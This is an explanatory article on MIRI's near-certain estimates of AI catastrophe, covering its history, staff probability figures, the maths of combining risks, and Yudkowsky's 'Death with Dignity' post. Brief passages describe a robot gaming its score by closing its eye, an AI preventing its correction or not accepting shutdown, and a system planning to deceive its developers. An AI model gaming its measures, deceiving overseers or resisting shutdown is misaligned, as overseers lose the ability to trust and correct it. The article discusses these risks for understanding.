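# MIRI's near-certain estimates of AI catastrophe and the reasons given for them

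## What is MIRI, and what exactly is being estimated?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. For much of its history it did technical research meant to make such systems safe. From 2022, its leaders said publicly that nobody was likely to work out how to do this in time and that AI would very probably destroy humanity. Some put the probability above 90%.

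Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and shaped much of its research. In 2009 he started LessWrong, the discussion site where a good part of this debate took place. Nate Soares was a software engineer at Google when he attended a MIRI workshop in December 2013. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI hired him in 2014 and made him executive director in 2015. He is now its president, and MIRI's *Team* page lists Malo Bourgon as chief executive. Rob Bensinger joined in 2013, works on communications, and wrote several of the posts that explain the institute's pessimism.

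### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, including science and engineering. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones, and predicts that it would arrive soon after AI reached human-level generality.

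Alignment means getting such a system to pursue goals that are safe for humans, but people set very different standards for success. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *AI alignment* describes the task as building an agent that brings about good outcomes. Yudkowsky's minimum is much lower. In a line that *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* quotes from his 2022 essay, he says he would accept a powerful AGI that did one decisive piece of superhuman engineering with less than even odds of killing more than a billion people. He is referring to this lower standard when he calls alignment lethally difficult.

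Some of the difficulty comes from how developers make AI systems. They choose a score, and an algorithm called gradient descent makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside a neural network to improve that score. Developers do not specify the network's goals directly. The resulting system scores well, but the score is only a stand-in for what the developers wanted.

The same summary gives the example of a cleaning robot whose task is to see no mess in the room. The robot can do this by tidying the room or, with less work, by closing its eye. If it closed its eye, a developer who looked only at its score would wrongly conclude that it had learned to clean. The mistake is harmless here because the owner can see the floor and change how the robot is scored. MIRI worries about systems capable enough to prevent that correction.

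Prosaic alignment is the attempt to solve the problem with ordinary machine learning of this kind, using methods such as better scores or closer supervision, without first developing a new theory of intelligence. MIRI's researchers disagreed about how promising it was, but its leaders never had much hope for it, and the institute worked on other approaches for most of the 2010s.

### The institute's path to 2021

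Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, aiming to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption after looking into it, and around 2003 the institute turned to what it then called the Friendly AI problem. From about 2006 to 2012, it put most of its effort into building a community of people interested in existential risk and better reasoning. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to mathematics.

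This work was called agent foundations. Soares and Benya Fallenstein set out the programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Its central question was how to specify an autonomous system that reliably pursues a given goal. One strand dealt with logical uncertainty, or what probability a reasoner should give to a mathematical statement that it has neither proved nor refuted. Another dealt with agents that must reason about later versions of themselves. A 2016 paper, "Logical Induction", gave a general method for assigning probabilities to logical statements, and a very positive outside review of it helped persuade the funder Open Philanthropy to grant MIRI $3.75 million the following year. MIRI failed at a more practical goal, which was to describe an AI that would let its operators shut it down but would not simply shut itself down.

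In 2017 the institute moved its main effort to a more engineering-heavy programme and kept most of it secret. Soares described the part he cared about most as a search for workable new foundations for alignable AI that did not rely on gradient descent. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed", and neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. The update also said that the research leadership remained quite pessimistic about most proposals from the rest of the field, so MIRI did not move back towards prosaic alignment.

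The admission concerned only the 2017 programme, not MIRI's theoretical research as a whole, and work on agent foundations continued. The update described two new theoretical frameworks as the most interesting public work of the year. In a comment on *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee speaking personally called the agent foundations team a clear success in retrospect and said the "research push of 2020/2021" had produced essentially nothing.

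It is less clear how strongly the failure shows that alignment is hard. Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the domain or flaws in the underlying theory. There have also been few attempts. One commenter on the 2024 strategy update guessed that 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar intellectual backgrounds. A few failures by like-minded people are some evidence that the problem is hard, but much weaker evidence that nobody else will succeed. MIRI's leaders had further reasons for expecting others to fail.

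### What "P(doom)" runs together

"P(doom)" is an informal name for a person's probability of AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky dislikes the trading of such numbers. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he complained that people with the same number may have wildly different models of the world, and that a useful figure has to depend on what people do. The post recommends at least giving separate probabilities for doom if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques and for doom all things considered, because a single number mixes how hard the problem is with how competently humanity will handle it.

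MIRI's central claim is conditional. *The Problem* states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. This leaves open whether anyone will do so. An unconditional estimate also has to account for the chance that governments stop the work, the science stalls, or much better methods arrive first.

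An estimate also depends on the period it covers. Ruin by 2040 cannot be more likely than ruin within the lifetime of someone who will outlive 2040, and a person who is unsure when AGI will arrive may consider ruin by 2040 much less likely. MIRI's researchers were unsure when the institute polled most of them in autumn 2023. Their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years, and the mean was 14.6 years, with one person estimating 52.

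Estimates also differ in the causes they include. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) gave an unconditional figure for "our lifetimes" that covers only misalignment. He left out misuse, in which people deliberately cause a disaster with an AI that does what they ask, because he thought a world competent enough to solve alignment would probably handle misuse tolerably well. Someone who expects people to misuse aligned AI in this way would have to add that risk to his figure.

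"Doom" has no fixed meaning. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use "existential risk" to cover extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy over a period of a few thousand years. In 2021 Bensinger surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, in one question because of too little technical safety research and in the other because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. The future could fall that far short with everybody still alive, so the answers are not estimates of the probability of extinction.

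One person's answers can be far apart. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives a 60% chance that humanity will build superintelligence within their lifetime by roughly present methods, a 10% chance that it will do so with a much better understanding, and a 30% chance that nobody will build it. They put the probability of ruin at 95% if developers use present methods and 30% if developers have the better understanding.

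| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ruin if developers use present methods | assumed | 95% |
| Ruin from misalignment within a lifetime | 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 | 60% |
| Ruin from misalignment by 2040, if half of the 60% falls before then and the better understanding comes later | 0.30 × 0.95 | about 29% |
| Ruin from misalignment or misuse within a lifetime, if misuse brings ruin in a tenth of the remaining futures | 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 | 64% |

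The four answers are consistent with one another, but events can change some without changing others. If a treaty cut the chance of building superintelligence by present methods from 60% to 30%, and nobody built it another way instead, the lifetime figure would drop from 60% to about 32%. The 95% would not change, since it covers only what happens if the treaty fails and superintelligence is built by present methods. A person can therefore be almost certain of the conditional claim and still think policy matters a great deal.

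One commenter on the post about P(doom) objected that techniques will have changed by the time anyone builds superintelligence, so a conditional figure that assumes present techniques may greatly overstate the risk. MIRI's phrase "anything like" current methods partly answers this objection, but it leaves unclear how much techniques would have to improve before the claim no longer applied to a project. Two people who both accept the 95% figure might disagree about that.

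### "And", "or" and correlation

Much of the dispute over these estimates is about how to combine smaller probabilities into a large one. The basic rule for two events is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. For a longer chain, each new factor assumes everything before it.

Cappelen and colleagues model destruction by AI as conjunctive, meaning that several things must all happen for it to occur. In their model, humanity has four ways to escape: the science may stall, a ban may hold, the AI's goals may turn out not to threaten humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals do. Destruction requires all four to fail, so its probability is the product of their chances of failure, and differences over single steps compound quickly. If each escape has a 10% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed,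 the probability of destruction is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. With 50% for each it is 6.25%, and with 90% it is 0.01%.

An outcome is disjunctive if any one of several things is enough for it. The easiest way to calculate its probability is to subtract the chance that none of them happens from one. If four independent dangers each have a 20% chance of happening, the chance that none happens is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so the chance that at least one happens is about 59%. Adding the four would give 80%, which is too high because it counts futures with several disasters more than once.

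Soares calls ruin disjunctive, meaning that many things have to go right for humanity to survive and a failure in one of them can be enough to ruin everything. This is equivalent to calling survival conjunctive. He wrote his post partly because people kept supposing that he saw catastrophe as a narrow target. Bensinger uses the terms in the same way, for a narrower question, in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He argues that AI could quickly outperform human scientists through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, and would stay near the human level for long only if all of those advantages were missing or weak.

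Correlation changes the results for both kinds of outcome. If survival depends on three independent requirements, each with a 50% chance of being met, humanity meets all three with probability 12.5%, and the chance of ruin is 87.5%. But the requirements might share a cause. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent, in which case each requirement has an 80% chance, or incompetent, in which case each has a 20% chance. Each requirement still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all three rises to 26% (half of 0.8³ plus half of 0.2³), and the chance of ruin falls to 74%. This is because meeting one requirement is evidence that the world is competent, which makes meeting the next more likely. The multiplication rule still works if each later factor is conditional on the earlier requirements being met: 0.50 × 0.68 × 0.76 is about 26%. Multiplying 0.50 by itself three times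 would wrongly treat the requirements as independent.

We can infer very little about the overall risk from a list of probabilities until we know how the items combine. With four independent items that each have a 50% chance of success, the probability of ruin is 6.25% if one success is enough to save humanity, as in the model of Cappelen and colleagues. It is 93.75% if humanity needs all four, as on a strict reading of Soares's claim. If the four instead always succeed or fail together, it is 50% whether humanity needs one success or all four.

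## What probabilities did MIRI's leaders and staff state?

The figures attributed to MIRI come from individuals, who gave them over about twelve years in newspaper interviews, blog posts, a survey and a podcast. Few of the figures measure the same thing. MIRI's leaders were pessimistic well before 2022 and became more so, while some of their colleagues were considerably less sure of catastrophe.

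### The estimates before 2022

In 2014, the year MIRI hired Soares, the *Financial Times* reported that he saw only a 5% chance of anyone programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. The newspaper was paraphrasing him and gave no time span. The figure would imply a 95% chance of ruin only if someone was certain to build advanced AI and nothing except such safeguards could save humanity.

Soares's estimate later rose above 5% for a time. In an April 2022 account of the leaders' views, which Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed, Bensinger recalled that Soares had given humanity a double-digit chance of success for at least one period after the January 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. The spirit of cooperation there had impressed Soares, and some important people had seemed to understand the problem. He later became more pessimistic again, partly because the political situation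 got worse and partly because he decided that those people understood less than he had thought.

"Double-digit" could mean 10% or 40%, so it is hard to tell how much Soares's estimate changed. But every reason in Bensinger's account is about people and politics, so at least in those years, the estimate depended a good deal on how competent Soares expected humanity to be. That judgement can change within a year even if the technical problem stays just as hard.

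Yudkowsky wrote in April 2022 that he had fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, and that he had partly burned himself out doing so. He did not say when this was, and a probability recalled years later is weaker evidence than one recorded at the time. Bensinger guessed that both men had moved gradually from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier".

Critics sometimes hold an older forecast against Yudkowsky. He once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", according to The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025). The failed forecast shows that he has been confident of a catastrophe before and been wrong, but it was about a different technology and has no bearing on how hard it is to align an AI. The reviewer thinks a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial prophet of doom, and still be right.

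### What other staff thought in 2021

The best evidence about the rest of the staff is a May 2021 survey on whether the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports 44 responses, and 17 of the people Bensinger asked worked at MIRI. The survey's two questions had no time limit and were not conditional on anyone building AGI.

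For the question about too little safety research, respondents were to imagine for comparison a world that had put a huge effort into the problem well before AGI arrived, such as ten thousand top researchers working for what felt to them like 200 years. A respondent who thought that good research would go unused, or that research alone would not be enough, could give a low answer to this question and a high one to the question about deployers' intentions. One respondent answered 20% and 90% because they thought research alone would not be enough.

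Five respondents gave MIRI as their affiliation. On the question about AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, they answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, with a mean of 80% and a median of 70%. For all respondents together, the mean was about 40% and the median 30%, so even the lowest MIRI answer was more than twice the overall median. The MIRI respondents were clearly more pessimistic than respondents overall, but three of the five were far from certain.

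Bensinger warned that with only five answers, the sample could be much more negative or much more positive than MIRI as a whole. Still, the 17 people at MIRI who got the survey did not all agree, since at least three were at 70% or below and at least two were above 95%. The other twelve did not answer, so the share of the 17 above 95% was somewhere between 12% and 82%.

The answers also depended on how respondents read the question. One respondent, who answered 98% and 96%, counted cases in which deployers did not care what their AI would do, reasoning that the deployers would still not have expected it to kill them. Without those cases, the 96% would have been more like 85%. Another respondent gave 50% but said that a narrower reading of the question would lower the answer to about 15%. The published comments do not show where either person worked.

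Bensinger had also overestimated how many people in the field shared his concern. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations, including MIRI, would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like the one about too little research. In 2021, 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who responded from those organisations (58%) did so. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but he also took the result as a reason to doubt his original prediction.

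A year later he used the survey to answer a rumour that everyone on MIRI's research team put humanity's chance of success below about 5%. He said this was false and that he did not think the range of views had changed much since the survey. He did accept that a plurality of the research leadership, weighted by influence over the institute's decisions, thought the chance very low, and that MIRI would act accordingly. MIRI did not tell its researchers what probability to hold.

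"MIRI's estimate" is therefore a fair name for the view that guided the institute, but the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares was not an agreed finding among its researchers. Their colleagues were less certain, though even the lowest of the five answers implies that a drastic loss is about twice as likely as not.

### "0%" and "more than 90%"

In 2021, Soares also multiplied the probabilities of several steps to estimate a 77% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Statements from 2022 made MIRI's pessimism famous.

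In his April 2022 post on "death with dignity", Yudkowsky wrote that doubling humanity's chances of survival would only take them from 0% to 0%. The sentence makes sense if he was rounding to the nearest percentage point, as with a rise from 0.2% to 0.4%. He cannot have meant a literal zero, since doubling it would change nothing. Bensinger confirmed at the time that the phrase was colloquial. In the same post, Yudkowsky imagined humanity attempting a hopeless alignment scheme with a chance of success closer to 0.1% than to zero, and described that as an improvement on the present course.

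He later denied that the post contained an estimate. In a reply that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, he said that it was about fighting for changes in the odds and "at no point tried to give an absolute number". Nobody can extract a precise probability from the post, but it also called survival unattainable, and readers who took him to mean a chance of survival well below 1% were not misreading him. The "0%" is good evidence of how he felt and of the rough size of his estimate, but not of whether he put the chance of catastrophe at 99% or 99.9%.

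In July 2022, Soares put the unconditional chance of ruin from misalignment "in our lifetimes" at more than 90%. That figure already allowed for the chance that humanity would avoid the alignment problem, for instance by learning to run copies of human brains on computers before anyone built AGI. He also wanted to correct several people who had recently taken him to be arguing that the chance of ruin was small and worth worrying about only because the harm would be so great.

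His statement is the clearest that either leader made, because he specified the event, the time span and how he accounted for ways the event might be avoided. His estimate is also far from what most AI researchers believe. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. The survey's event and time span differ somewhat from his, but not nearly enough to explain the gap.

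### Figures from interviews, 2023 to 2026

Yudkowsky did give probabilities in conversation, though he disliked them. The easiest one to trace comes from Kevin Roose, a technology journalist who profiled him for the *New York Times* in September 2025. In *DoomsdAI*, the version reprinted by the Indian newspaper DT Next, Roose recalls that when they first met, Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5% chance that AI was going to kill him. Roose does not date the meeting or report any condition on the estimate. The remark suggests a timeframe, since AI could kill Roose only within his lifetime, but Yudkowsky may not have been choosing his words that carefully.

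An online list of P(doom) estimates gives another figure for Yudkowsky, more than 95%, without a date. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, while 99.5% means odds of 199 to 1, about ten times as high. Moving from 95% to 99.5% would require evidence about ten times as likely to turn up if humanity is doomed as if it is not. Nothing Yudkowsky said publicly about these figures shows that he meant to distinguish between them. Both are consistent with a report by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, which said after the book came out that his pessimism had remained stable since 2022.

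The most recent figure is from Soares, who appeared in October 2026 on *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, a podcast by Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*. In *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Gioino (2026) reports that Thompson asked Soares whether he thought there was more than a 50% chance that humans would not be around in ten years. Soares answered that, as things looked to him, the chance "that we don't have a decade" was above 50%. He also said that he had put nothing into his retirement account for about ten years. He presumably already doubted around 2016 that he would live to need the money, so the belief behind the new figure is probably old.

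Soares's 50% estimate covers only ten years, so it is not a reduction from his 90% estimate, which covers a longer period. For example, if his lifetime estimate were still 92% and he expected 60% of that risk to fall in the next ten years, his ten-year estimate would be 0.92 × 0.60, or about 55%. Another 37% would fall after 2036, leaving humanity an 8% chance of escaping altogether.

The October answer does not confirm the older figure either. Someone with a lifetime estimate of 60% could say that ruin within ten years was more likely than not if they expected nearly all of the danger to come early. Thompson's question also covered humans no longer being around for any reason, while the 2022 figure excluded misuse. The answer does show that Soares expects dangerously capable AI soon, though this need not be a change of mind. The median MIRI researcher in the 2023 poll expected AGI in nine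 years, around 2032, which is well within Thompson's decade.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, is one of the few people who have given a number for the same ten years. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger's and Soares's figures are both minimums, so in principle the two could hold the same estimate.

In the same interview, Soares said that he did not think the outcome was inevitable, and TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we could absolutely still stop this race". He compared his confidence to that of a chess player facing the champion Magnus Carlsen. The player can be sure of losing without knowing which piece will give checkmate. The comparison assumes that the game has begun, and Soares wants humanity not to start it.

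| Date | Who | Figure | Event | Span and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Soares | 5% | Sufficient safeguards in advanced AI | No span; newspaper's paraphrase |
| After January 2015 | Soares | 10% or more | Humanity succeeds | No span; Bensinger's recollection |
| Undated | Yudkowsky | About 50% | Humanity survives | No span; his own recollection in 2022 |
| May 2021 | Five MIRI staff | 66%, 70%, 70%, 96%, 98% | Future drastically less valuable because AI did not do what its deployers intended | No time limit; unconditional |
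| 2021 | Soares | 77% | Existential catastrophe | By 2070 |
| April 2022 | Yudkowsky | "0%" | Humanity survives | No span; colloquial |
| July 2022 | Soares | More than 90% | Ruin from misalignment | "Our lifetimes"; unconditional |
| Undated, published 2025 | Yudkowsky | 99.5% | AI kills the journalist he was talking to | None stated |
| October 2026 | Soares | More than 50% | Humans no longer around | Within ten years |

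### Why MIRI staff came to dislike the question

The programmer Tim Tyler used the term "P(doom)" in a LessWrong comment as early as 2009, but it became widely known only in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. By then many people associated it with Yudkowsky. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, one commenter told him that this was a predictable result of his April 2022 post, in which he had described the odds of success as remote.

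Yudkowsky had other objections besides the missing conditions and the differences between people's models. He wrote that he had spent two decades telling people to stop swapping made-up AI arrival dates at parties, and that they had now started swapping probabilities of catastrophe. He thought most of them had no training in judging probabilities, so they could not express much by giving one. He also thought that forcing a rough intuition into a number could damage the intuition, and he avoided doing it himself. Above all, he thought people used the number to identify themselves, as they might use an astrological sign, and that this made it harder for them to think calmly about the underlying questions.

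He proposed that people instead ask each other what minimum policy would be both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Their answers would show what they thought the danger was and what they thought would stop it.

Several commenters were unconvinced. One asked whose policy he meant, since a treaty is very different from a rule for a single company, and pointed out that several measures might work together even if none was sufficient alone. Another said it would be crazy to discuss the risk of an AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate, especially for someone with views as strong as Yudkowsky's. A third did not know of any longer defence of the idea that numbers make thinking harder, and said numbers had the obvious advantage that people can check several of them for consistency.

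The objection about consistency is a good one. Readers can compare Soares's statements from 2022 and 2026 only because he gave numbers and time spans, and they can't check Yudkowsky's "0%" in the same way. The record supports Yudkowsky on the narrower point that people learn very little from a figure without an event and a time span.

Not everyone at MIRI gave up on numbers. In 2022 Bensinger argued that high and low values of P(doom) were both just claims about the world, and that publishing a high value should not require a stronger justification than publishing a low one. In 2023 he responded to the vagueness of P(doom) by making a chart that recorded people's views on many separate questions, whereas Yudkowsky would have replaced the P(doom) question altogether.

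The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, discussed that claim in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a philosophy blogger's review that called the two overconfident. Harms wrote that the book argues that superintelligence built with modern methods would kill everyone, but not that readers should be more than 90% sure of this. It leaves them to decide how sure they are. He thought a non-expert who became as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares after reading only this short book would be making a mistake, because their pessimism came from years of looking for solutions and finding none.

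Harms detests the P(doom) question partly because it moves the discussion from the danger to the person describing it. He also objects that a single number leaves out what people could do. The reviewer had counted a possible worldwide ban among his reasons for thinking catastrophe unlikely. A person who thinks superintelligence would be deadly but expects governments to ban it would then give the same low number as a person who thinks it would be harmless, even though only the first thinks survival depends on the ban. Harms wrote that MIRI's staff predict "conditional doom, but also conditional hope".

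The conditional claim is clearer than a bare P(doom) and easier to act on, but a critic can still ask why Yudkowsky and Soares are so sure of it. Writing "everyone dies" without a qualifier conveys near-certainty even without a percentage, and they call the claim "an easy call".

The conditional claim also leaves out the probability that someone builds superintelligence. Harms lists as a separate thesis of the book that humanity might plausibly build it with something like modern methods, and says that its authors do not consider this an easy call. Soares's 2022 estimate of a more than 90% chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes requires a more than 90% chance that someone builds an AI capable of causing it. If such an AI would bring ruin 95% of the time, the chance that someone builds it must be at least about 95%. A reader could accept everything in the book and still arrive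 at a much lower number than Soares did by giving governments a better chance of stopping the work.

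## What did "death with dignity" mean?

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post whose title announced "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. The post was about what people should do if they think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. By "dignity" he meant any improvement in humanity's chance of survival, however small, so he was not telling anyone to accept defeat. He thought people would work harder and reason better if they aimed at such improvements without counting on surviving.

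### The problem of motivation

Yudkowsky began with the claim that survival was unattainable. Nobody had solved alignment, he did not expect the research programmes he discussed to solve it in time, and he did not think that persuading people of the danger would be enough. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both understood the danger and stopped, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

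People find it hard to keep working on those terms. A researcher who could double humanity's chance of survival from 30% to 60% would have no trouble staying motivated, but if the same researcher could only double it from 0.1% to 0.2%, they would still expect everyone to die. With about eight billion people alive, that extra tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average, before counting anybody born later. Yudkowsky worried that it would feel like nothing, and that people would stop trying or comfort themselves with plans that could not work.

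A short summary by another LessWrong user, *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, describes three ways to stay motivated when survival is very unlikely. People could change their psychology so that tiny chances motivated them, which would be best but has rarely worked. They could change their beliefs by persuading themselves that some plan was likely to succeed. Or they could change their goal from survival to improving the odds of survival, as Yudkowsky proposed. Changing beliefs is risky because people draw further conclusions from them, so someone who adopts one false prediction about AI will soon make others. Changing the goal is also risky, since the best action for the new goal may sometimes differ from the best action for the old one, but according to the summary, Yudkowsky thought this would do less damage.

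Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI company whose staff find signs that a system may be planning to deceive them. The managers hear the warning and go ahead anyway, for reasons that sound sensible. Everyone dies, but with more dignity than if nobody had looked for the signs, because humanity came a little closer to surviving.

### Dignity as log odds

Yudkowsky defined the unit of dignity in terms of humanity's log odds of survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and

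log odds = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Log odds in base 2 are measured in bits, and gaining one bit doubles the odds. A 0.1% chance is odds of 1 to 999. One more bit makes the odds 2 to 999, or about 0.2%. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1, and one more bit makes them 2 to 1, or about 67%.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Log odds (bits) | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
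| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −10.0 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.6 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −3.2 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +3.2 | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Plotting the probability against the number of bits gives an S-shaped curve, which Yudkowsky called the logistic success curve. It is steepest at 50% and nearly flat at both ends, so people at the bottom can do a great deal of work and barely change the probability. On the log-odds scale the curve becomes a straight line, and every doubling of the odds counts the same.

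The straight line also makes it easier to see how small contributions add up. Ten projects worth one bit each would raise a 0.1% chance to about 51%. The first project would add a tenth of a percentage point and the last about 17 points, but only because of the other nine. Yudkowsky accepted this in principle but told readers not to get their hopes up. He expected a handful of projects to contribute a few bits, and further bad news to make the situation look worse.

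The curve was also part of his reason for working less hard than he had when he put survival at around 50%. One bit adds about 170 times as much probability at 50% as it does at 0.1%.

Bits are useful even to people who reject his pessimism. One commenter disagreed with most of the post's factual claims but liked the measure, because people with very different estimates can agree on how many bits an advance is worth. Suppose that after a major breakthrough, a pessimist lowers the risk of catastrophe from 99% to 98% and an optimist lowers it from 20% to 10%. The optimist's change is ten times as large in percentage points, but the two are close in bits, at 1.0 for the pessimist and 1.2 for the optimist.

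Another commenter pointed out that log odds are a bad thing to maximise for their own sake. Suppose one policy gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The second policy is better because it gives a 0.55% chance overall. But its average log odds are the same as those of a fixed 0.32% chance, so anyone who maximised average log odds would reject it and make extinction more likely.

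A defender of the measure replied that the long-term aim is still to raise the ordinary probability of survival, and that log odds are a short-term guide for people who expect many more opportunities to improve their position. Similarly, a gambler who expects to bet again refuses a 51% chance of doubling all his money if the other 49% means bankruptcy. This answers the objection, as long as people go back to ordinary probabilities when they face a choice like the one above.

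### The rules Yudkowsky drew from it

Much of the post is a series of questions from an imaginary reader, with Yudkowsky's answers. Early on, the reader proposes a clever scheme for saving the world and argues that it makes sense to act as if the scheme will work, because if it can't, everyone is dead anyway.

This is partly right. Only futures in which actions matter should affect the choice between them, because a future in which humanity is doomed whatever anyone does gives no reason to prefer one action to another. The mistake is to assume that the futures that matter are those in which one favourite scheme works. Yudkowsky thought that if humanity survived, it would more likely be because something turned out easier than he expected, in a way nobody had predicted, and people were in a position to use it.

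The mistake can lower humanity's chance of survival, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a scheme has a 0.1% chance of saving humanity, and there is also a 1% chance of an unforeseen opportunity, which humanity would use successfully half the time. If the scheme used up so much money and goodwill that humanity could use the opportunity successfully only a quarter of the time, it would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival but subtract 0.25.

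Yudkowsky also thought that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they reason that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. After three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a 0.1% chance of being real. He expected even the 10% estimates to be too high, because he believed that surprises usually make a difficult project harder. In a field like this, he wrote, a scheme that seems sure to work in theory might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seems to have a 40% chance has none. He gave no data for these figures, which are better read as a warning against optimism than as estimates.

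When the imaginary reader asked whether to pretend that everything is fine, Yudkowsky objected partly on practical grounds. If well-meaning people lie whenever it seems useful, nobody can learn anything from what they say. If a real opportunity appeared, they would have to persuade the people they had deceived to act on it quickly, and those people would have no reason to believe them. He advised against public displays of panic because they lead others to associate belief in the danger with people who cannot control themselves. But he no longer thought that anyone should keep quiet for fear of causing panic, since he had tried that for a while and it had not particularly worked.

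He took a similar view of desperate and unethical measures. His example was robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. Some people see at once that the robber may get caught, that the cause will get a bad name, and that everyone is worse off if nobody can trust a bank. He told those who notice only the money going to the poor to stop reasoning about expected utility and rely on their ordinary sense of good and bad behaviour. He also asked why anyone would break their ethical rules for a plan that was going to fail.

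One commenter disagreed, and thought people should adopt a strategy that broke ethical rules if it improved the odds of success by even one in 100,000. They hoped to use propaganda to win support for measures such as halting the supply of computer chips indefinitely. Yudkowsky asked how likely this was to work, and whether the world would survive even if it gained three or six more years. The commenter conceded that the odds were low.

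The argument that unethical plans will fail anyway is weaker than the argument about trust. Yudkowsky wrote that he would do something extreme and unethical only if it would really save the world, and that no such act would. This wouldn't deter a reader who believed they had found an exception. That reader would still have a reason to hold back because deception damages cooperation, even when a plan looks promising.

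The rules still allow a lot of work. In a discussion published in November 2021, Yudkowsky had already said that preparing for an unknown "miracle" probably looked like trying to die with more dignity. He used "miracle" to mean a welcome development that his understanding of the problem did not predict, though not necessarily a very improbable one. For instance, he wanted a group of trustworthy people who could run large machine-learning experiments without publishing the results, because he thought humanity would probably need such a group to take advantage of a miracle. Bensinger recommended working out in advance what evidence would show that a miracle had happened, and what people should do then.

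### How much of it was a joke

Near the end, the imaginary reader notices the date and asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky answers, calling it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters became that desperate. When the reader is relieved, Yudkowsky tells them to decide which world to live in by working out what is true.

In the comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, Bensinger said that, as far as he knew, only two parts of the post were jokes. One was the title, since neither a high probability of doom nor a way of coping with it is a strategy. The other was the answer about April Fool's Day, which half pretended that the rest was a joke. He said everything else was Yudkowsky's honest opinion in his usual loose language. Yudkowsky used the same phrase without any apparent joke in the November 2021 discussion, which supports Bensinger's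 account.

The false reassurance conflicts with the post's advice not to offer any. One commenter said that if Yudkowsky thought things were this desperate, the answer was a lie. The defence was that a false statement deceives nobody when everyone knows it is false, especially on 1 April. But some readers did not know, and one wrote afterwards that perhaps it was a joke. Another suggested that Yudkowsky wanted to give people who could not bear the truth an excuse to dismiss it. The text supports this, since he introduced the exchange as an easy line of retreat for people who might panic. He was willing to let such readers believe something false, though he put the truth in plain view for anyone who kept reading.

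Some people also misread the title as news about MIRI's plans. Bensinger denied that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk, would require staff to think in terms of death with dignity, or would refuse to become more optimistic if the situation improved. MIRI's researchers did not need Yudkowsky's or Soares's approval to choose their direction, and the 2021 survey suggested that they did not all share the leaders' pessimism.

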